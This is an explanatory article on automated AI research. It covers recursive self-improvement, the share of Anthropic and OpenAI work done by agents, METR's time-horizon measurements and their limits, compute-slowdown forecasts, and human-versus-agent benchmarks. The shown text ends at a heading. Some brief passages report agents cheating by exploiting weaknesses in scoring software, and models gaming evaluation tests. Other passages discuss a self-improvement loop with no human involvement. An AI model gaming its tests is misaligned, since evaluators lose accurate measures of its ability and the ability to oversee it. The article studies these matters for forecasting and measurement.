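# Human experts and automated AI research: long tasks, scarce feedback and the cost of compute

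## How AI research works and what could slow its automation

AI research automation is the transfer of AI development from people to AI systems. The work includes having ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now give a large part of it to agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. For example, it can edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent if it runs in such a loop with tools and memory, but not if it answers once and stops.

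Automated AI research attracts attention because better AI systems can do more of the research that produces better AI systems. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

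Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the next round of improvement better. The AI Security Institute uses the term only when the loop is fully automated, with no need for human intervention. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some AI companies apply it to any contribution AI makes to better models, while others apply it only to a process that runs on its own. The broader definition is more useful for asking what might slow the loop, because a loop that includes people can still speed up.

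Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger idea, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute (computing power) and other outside inputs stay fixed. A company could automate nearly all its research and still not achieve this if each further gain needed more chips than the last.

### Origins of the idea

In 1965, the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design machines better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, added a threshold in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average and dies out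 if it sets off fewer. By this analogy, an AI system could improve itself many times and still stop, if each improvement leads to fewer than one more on average.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates the growth that such a loop would have to exceed. Each year, it estimates, the compute that a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a threefold gain lets a laboratory match last year's model with a third of the compute. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute".

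With hardware and spending fixed, only the threefold gain remains. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if AI researchers kept raising that rate on the same machines. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow any such acceleration eventually, but wrote that nobody yet knows at what point they set in.

### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a team suspects a language model would learn faster if it saw its training texts in a different order. Deciding to pursue this question takes experienced people's time but almost no compute. It requires research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Feedback on this skill is slow, because the team learns whether it chose well only after doing the rest of the work. It rarely learns what the ideas it dropped would have led to. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro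 and Jack Clark described how staff grow into such decisions. A newcomer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced engineer works on a network that slows under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter.

Then a person or an agent writes the code that reorders the texts. Using an agent requires inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Feedback comes within minutes, since the program runs or crashes and its automatic tests pass or fail. Much of coding is therefore a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can easily check the result. Tests miss some problems, so a second reader reviews the change before it enters the shared codebase. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now does part of this review. When the company looked back at old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the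 bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

The team now trains two small models, one with the old order and one with the new, and compares how well each predicts text that was not in its training data. This step uses experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. A run may take hours or days, and its score is noisy, so the team repeats the runs before trusting a small difference. Agents already do much of this work. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them.

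An improvement found in a small model can disappear in a large one, so researchers next repeat the comparison at larger sizes, and each comparison costs more and takes longer than the last. For example, in a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on an open question in AI safety, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

If the gain survives, the new order goes into the main training run. This run requires a great deal of data, as well as training compute on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the laboratory can afford few such runs. Part of the run is usually reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it based on a score, so the laboratory also needs a supply of tasks with trustworthy scores. Feedback during a run consists of error curves and breakdowns, and finding the cause of a breakdown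 takes skill. In an example from Favaro and Clark, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude isolated the obscure debugging setting at fault, which would normally have taken two to three days.

Evaluation takes more inference compute, plus the time of specialists who write the tests and read the answers. A score can mislead because the model may have exploited a weakness in the test without getting better at the task. Over the months after release, the company learns from customers what they use the model for and where it fails. The company also uses the new model internally, as an agent in the next development cycle.

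### How much of the work AI does now

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably too low, because Anthropic's records have gaps and some of the remaining lines were written by other software rather than people. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Line counts overstate Claude's share of research, though, because they ignore how difficult the code was to write, and coding is only one step of the research cycle.

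The other figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September 2026. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Mint reported that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a person supervises. According to Inc. Russia, AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, but Anthropic has recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

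The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months needs careful interpretation. A task counts towards the index once Claude does most of it, so a moderate gain in ability can push many tasks past that threshold at once. Both figures also come from Anthropic, which said in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings.

METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, has since examined some of the evidence by reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published its findings on 5 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried a summary by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He accepted that Anthropic's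 many redactions make the work harder for others to check.

In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, and it reports how active its agents are. Its average researcher directs agent work equal to nearly six eight-hour days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, according to Inc. Russia, which cited a letter by the AI Security Institute. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the agents' use in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. These figures measure input and don't show how much of the activity was useful.

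OpenAI's success rates are more informative. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. An AI system can evidently write most of a company's lines of code and still fail at some of its hardest coding tasks.

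People still choose what to work on, and Anthropic has tried to measure how secure their advantage in making that choice is. Its researchers took 129 moments from real working sessions between January and March 2026 when a person had taken a detour. They showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

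The researchers had picked moments when the person's choice could have been improved. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the person's choice only about 20% of the time. The tests are good evidence that the models are improving, but weak evidence that they match a researcher who is choosing well. They also cover only the next step within an investigation, which is a smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

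### What could slow the loop

When AI speeds up only some steps of the research cycle, the other steps limit how fast the whole cycle can run. If a tenth of the cycle's time goes to a step that AI cannot speed up, the cycle can never run more than ten times as fast, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, when agents produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

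Forecasters tried to list such obstacles before most of the figures above existed. The timelines forecast of April 2025 that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, dealt with the distance between mastering a benchmark of research engineering and automating the coding of a leading laboratory. Its authors named several gaps:

- tasks that take people a long time
- large and complex codebases
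- work without feedback from outside
- several interacting projects at once
- skills specific to frontier AI development
- cost and speed

Nineteen months later, the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But the letter also named possible obstacles, which Inc. Russia listed as shortages of compute and new training data, and the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

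One uncertainty is whether agents can keep a long research project on track, and do so for less than a person would cost. OpenAI's 46% concerns tasks of two to four hours, whereas a research project can run for weeks, during which small mistakes pile up and early results overturn the plan.

Scarce feedback may be the harder obstacle. Chen and colleagues found that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. Software tests can check a model's work thousands of times a day, while a research direction produces one result after months, often an ambiguous one. It is unclear how well a system can learn to do long tasks from so little feedback, or how well it can do them with no feedback along the way.

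The need to test ideas could also slow automation. Even a flawless researcher would have to wait for a training run to finish and would need chips to run it on. When agents produce ideas easily, more experiments wait to be run, and the agents occupy chips that could have run them. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, objected that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and its hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. His objection is strongest against a loop that runs without people, since laboratories can supply the hardware and testing themselves. It is still unclear whether they can supply enough of both to keep pace with the ideas.

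Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic will voluntarily wait two weeks before it uses any new advanced model to build successors. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed 60 to 90 days. A main training run takes weeks or months, so the two-week wait would noticeably slow the development cycle only if the other stages became much faster than they are today.

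## How long a task AI systems can complete

Researchers usually measure how well agents handle long tasks by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the task, and the agent may need much less time to complete it. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

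### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a trading simulator to use graphics chips, with the aim of making it 30 times faster. Seven more eight-hour tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning.

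METR first paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The team used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

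METR then ran each agent about eight times on every task, and software scored each run as a success or failure. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, and the agent passed these only if it matched a human result. A later METR note on ways to measure agents calls this a binary time horizon, since an agent that narrowly misses the human score gets the same zero as one that achieves nothing. A continuous version would get more information from each run by converting the agent's score into the time a person needs to reach it. The note also describes the expenditure horizon, which compares people and agents on equal budgets.

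Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's successes and failures. The chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from eight hours to sixteen.

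Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete 50% of the time. A model that completed half of eight-hour tasks would therefore reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 80 minutes to two hours.

### The series and its doubling time

Horizons have grown from seconds to many hours in seven years. The table below combines figures from Kwa and colleagues and METR's page with rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR changed its tasks during this period, so small differences between rows mean little.

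| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Cotra |
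| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR |

The estimate of a model's time horizon can change considerably even when the model stays the same. On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes.

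On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress on the fastest estimate of the trend.

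Estimates of how fast the 50% horizon is growing depend heavily on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. On METR's larger set of tasks, the estimated doubling time was 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year if they double every 207 days, sevenfold at 131 days and 17-fold at 89 days.

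Other estimates from the same chart fall in between. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the January figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or 23 months at the slowest of these rates and ten months at the fastest.

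It is hard to say how much of the speed-up is real. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. Lee is more cautious because the acceleration in early 2026 rests on the newest models, which have the noisiest horizon estimates, and could be a statistical artefact.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers some indirect support for a real speed-up. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while outside this range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the length of task AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is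 therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

The best models covered most of this easy range in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. Over the next 14 months, the length of task they could complete rose 18-fold, from 40 minutes to about 12 hours, even though this range was harder to cover. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is roughly right, doubling times understate how much progress sped up after 2024.

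### Where the measurement gives out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The longest of the original tasks took 30 hours, and very few were close to that long. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the 16 hours it reported for that model is only a lower bound.

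The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. Cotra notes that researchers more often had to guess these times, because paying experts to spend several days on one task is expensive. In the original data, only 286 of 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and the average time excludes the failed attempts.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it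 did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the trend itself could be wrong.

Cheating also complicates the measurements. METR looks for runs in which the agent may have exploited a weakness in the scoring software, and several people review them before METR decides the score. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust. Because the set contains so few long tasks, rescoring a handful of runs can greatly change the longest time-horizon estimates.

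More long tasks would make the estimates more precise, but the horizon would still describe only a particular kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who do them are new to the problem, which METR compares to being a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to roughly one to three hours of work for someone who already knows the code.

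Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources, even after the researchers adjusted for task length. But performance improved about as fast on these tasks as on tidier ones, so messiness may delay when agents reach a given level of ability without slowing their rate of improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reported success rates for agents working alone on the company's research tasks. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents thus had close to even odds on tasks of two to four hours. On METR's suite, the task length at which an Anthropic model had even odds was at least 16 hours in the spring, so the gap is at least fourfold.

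Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the gap is far wider. Naam calculated 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from general capability scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such projections implied.

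Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's time horizons don't carry over directly to a laboratory's work. The exact multiples are less reliable because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a fifth of the requests were impossible or badly worded, even a perfect agent could complete no more than 80% of them, however short they were. Naam's adjustment for this covers only OpenAI's data and depends on guesses about how common such requests are.

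*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models on 20 November. Newsroom America reported that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

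### Why success falls with length

METR's logistic curve describes how success declines without explaining it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, suggested a simple explanation in 2025. In his account an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, measured in human time, so success decays in the same way as a radioactive substance:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

If a task were a chain of steps and any uncorrected error ruined the result, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

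Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last. It adds a shape parameter, k:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

This is Ord's formula when k equals 1. When k is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton estimated k at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. People often go wrong early by misunderstanding the problem, and after that they learn the task while doing it.

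The two formulas fit the data about equally well, since METR has few measurements far beyond a model's 50% horizon, but they give very different predictions for long tasks. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right about the decline. The table shows the predicted success rates of a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours on tasks that take a 40-hour week and a 160-hour month. The last row uses METR's logistic formula, with β chosen so that the curve passes through both horizons reported for Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

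| Curve | 80% horizon | Success at 40 hours | Success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 5.2 hours | 18% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 3.2 hours | 27% | 3% |
| Logistic | 3.1 hours | 32% | 13% |

For a month-long task, an agent would need about a thousand attempts per success on the first curve, 32 on the second and eight on the third. If software can recognise a correct result using little compute, thirty attempts may be acceptable, but a thousand rarely would be.

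The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is much closer to the Weibull figure than to Ord's. Its 50% horizon could be longer than 16 hours, which would make a constant chance of failure fit even worse. With a 50% horizon of 24 hours, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 7.7 hours, and the Weibull curve with k = 0.7 gives 4.8 hours. Matching the model's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would then require a k of about 0.55. The Weibull curve's closer fit only weakly supports Hamilton, because METR read both horizons off its own fitted curve and did not measure them separately.

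OpenAI's figures can also be used to test whether the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task. If it does, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so they should have succeeded on about 21% of tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI measured 35%. In March, the expected figure was 5% and OpenAI measured 13%. Even a Weibull curve with k = 0.7, which falls more slowly, predicts only 28% for October. Errors in the estimated task lengths could explain part of the difference, because putting tasks in the wrong group makes the two groups' success rates look more alike.

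Even a clear decline in the failure rate would not prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the hard ones produce most of the early failures. For example, an agent could have a constant hourly chance of failure within each task, but a 50% horizon of 4 hours on half of the tasks and 64 hours on the rest. It would then complete about 45% of all 16-hour tasks and 9% of all 160-hour tasks, which looks like a strongly declining failure rate.

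METR's data suggests that AI systems often either succeed at a given task every time or fail every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success depended more on the task than on luck during the run. Further attempts help a laboratory only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds.

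Three kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- results on tasks about ten times longer than a model's 50% horizon, with measured human times
- many runs of the same task, to separate luck from differences between tasks
- a record of when each failed run made its fatal mistake

Testing older models could already provide some of this evidence. If a model with a 48-minute horizon attempted each of 31 eight-hour tasks six times (186 runs), a constant chance of failure would predict no successes or perhaps one, the Weibull curve about six, and the logistic curve about 23. A few unusually easy tasks could still distort the results, so the test would need a wide range of long tasks.

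Hamilton saw no sign that larger models have a lower k, although his estimates for single models are very uncertain. If k stays the same as models improve, progress on month-long tasks has to come from longer 50% horizons. With k at 0.7, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 800 hours to complete 80% of month-long tasks.

### If compute grows more slowly

Extrapolating the trend also assumes that whatever drives it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the driver is compute. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves through experiments:

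dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute, and b and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^b. As A rises, further gains become harder to find, so the rate stays constant only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/b times as fast as experimental compute.

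If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model and let their number keep growing at its usual rate, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. Horizons, most of them inferred from other benchmarks, rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. The estimated exponent was 0.454, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times longer. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The authors do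 not consider this decisive, because the data cover only two families and the gains seemed to level off at the top. They also estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. They note that this closely matches an estimate by Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), but their own confidence interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. If the gains from compute are also assumed to diminish, the delay to a 50% horizon of one week grows from two years to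 seven.

The model assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress and that AI researchers add nothing to it. These assumptions rule out self-sustaining acceleration, so the model can't show whether automated research would make up for slower growth in compute.

Since 2024, horizons have doubled every 89 to 131 days instead of every 207. For the proportional rule to explain this, compute would have to have grown 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast as before. *METR Time Horizons* suggests another cause: laboratories have been moving compute into reinforcement learning from a low starting point. That shift can give only a one-time boost, and the commentary predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending.

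The length of the delay depends on how long horizons become before compute growth slows. If horizons kept doubling every four months from Claude Mythos Preview's levels, the 50% horizon would reach one month around mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection. The 80% horizon would reach one month in early 2028, about when that slowdown begins.

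## Humans and agents given the same time or money

A time horizon describes how long a task an agent can finish, but many research problems have no natural end. For example, there is usually room to make a program run a little faster or a language model predict text a little better. Such problems have a numerical score, so researchers can give people and agents the same amount of time or money and compare their scores.

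### Equal hours

In 2024, METR compared human experts and agents given the same amount of time on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that it later reused to measure time horizons. Across seven environments, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When both groups had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made fast progress at first but gained little from extra time, while the experts kept improving.

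METR has since pointed to the same pattern in PaperBench (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research. Agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

The agents of 2026 get much further on problems with a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, compares recent models' scores with scores that Anthropic equates with a number of hours of human work. The first task in its table is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on AI chips.

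| Task | Human threshold | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours | 372× | 431× | 449× |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | below 5.3 in 40 hours | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Speeding up language-model training, easy version | above 4× in 4–8 hours | 51× | 70× | 69× |
| Speeding up language-model training, hard version | above 4× in 4–8 hours | no score | 8.4× | 14.2× |
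| Teaching a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning | above 12 in 4 hours | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Writing a novel compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% in 40 hours | 70% | 85% | 81% |

Claude Opus 5 missed the 40-hour thresholds on the forecasting and compiler tasks, although the other two models passed the forecasting threshold. Anthropic used to treat failure on these tasks as evidence that a model couldn't speed up research much. Recent models pass nearly all of them, so the company now reports the scores only for comparison.

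Passing a threshold is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the thresholds in the table represent a working day or less. On the kernel task, Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. People therefore also make most of their progress on this task on the first day, so an agent can beat their 40-hour score without making the kind of progress that people make in a full week on a deeper problem. The thresholds also limit only the human's hours, so an agent could pass one while costing more than a person would.

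In June, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, the company used it in daily work and concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. AI had sped up engineering much more than it had improved research judgement.

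Models also still fail at some debugging that experienced people can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that had each taken its researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which is below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The comparison favours people, because OpenAI chose bugs that its own researchers had solved. Still, an unsolved bug can waste an entire experiment's compute, so nine failures in 41 would be a serious problem for a laboratory with no one to step in.

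Agents also gain less when someone has already improved the code. In the easy version of the language-model task, Claude Opus 5 made training 69 times faster on average. In the hard version, which starts from optimised code and gives the agent a more neutral prompt, it made training 14 times faster on average.

### Why agents stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple explanation for both the fast start and the stall. They compare the possible improvements to a program with apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person picks more slowly and can reach them all. The share of apples remaining on the tree is

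λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick. The second covers the high apples, which agents can't reach, so spending on agents doesn't change it.

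Suppose a tree has 100 apples and an agent can reach 40 of them. Each $1,000 of human work picks 20% of the apples left on the tree, and each $1,000 of agent work picks 95% of the apples left within the agent's reach.

| Total spending | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 38 |
| $2,000 | 36 | 40 |
| $3,000 | 49 | 40 |

In an apple-picking analogy, the agent picks 38 apples with the first $1,000 but only two with the second, because hardly any are left within its reach. For the same reason, running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. A second person with another $1,000 would still pick 16 apples.

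Spending $1,000 on each picks 50 apples, which is more than either picks alone for $2,000. The best plan is to start with the agent and switch to people once the last dollar spent on the agent brings in no more than a dollar spent on a person would. In the model this happens when agent spending reaches

(1/r_A) × ln( λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H) )

which is about $700 in the example, after the agent has picked 35 apples. Every further dollar should go to people.

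The agent leaves fewer apples on the tree, but each $1,000 of human work still picks 20% of those that remain. A new agent therefore brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the old human rate until a better agent can reach higher apples. Many other models of automated research assume that AI multiplies researchers' productivity, which permanently speeds up progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice, since companies release AI models often and each human discovery can open up new work for agents.

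AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%. Karpathy said he had missed these improvements himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. In AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, the agent achieved one of the largest speed-ups, 142-fold, by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard fast library.

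Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one the agent can reach, so their model can't predict which improvements agents will find. They do suggest where low apples are likely to be plentiful. Agents should do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where each idea is cheap to test, and worse in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where finding out whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive.

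The two authors also tried to estimate how long a professional would need to do the work the agents can do. On a "very loose" reading of the evidence from March 2026, they put it at about a week in one passage and about a month in another. No single estimate can stay accurate for long, because an agent has much less left to improve in code that another agent has already improved. The model leaves out AI's help to human researchers and any shortage of compute for experiments.

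### The expenditure horizon

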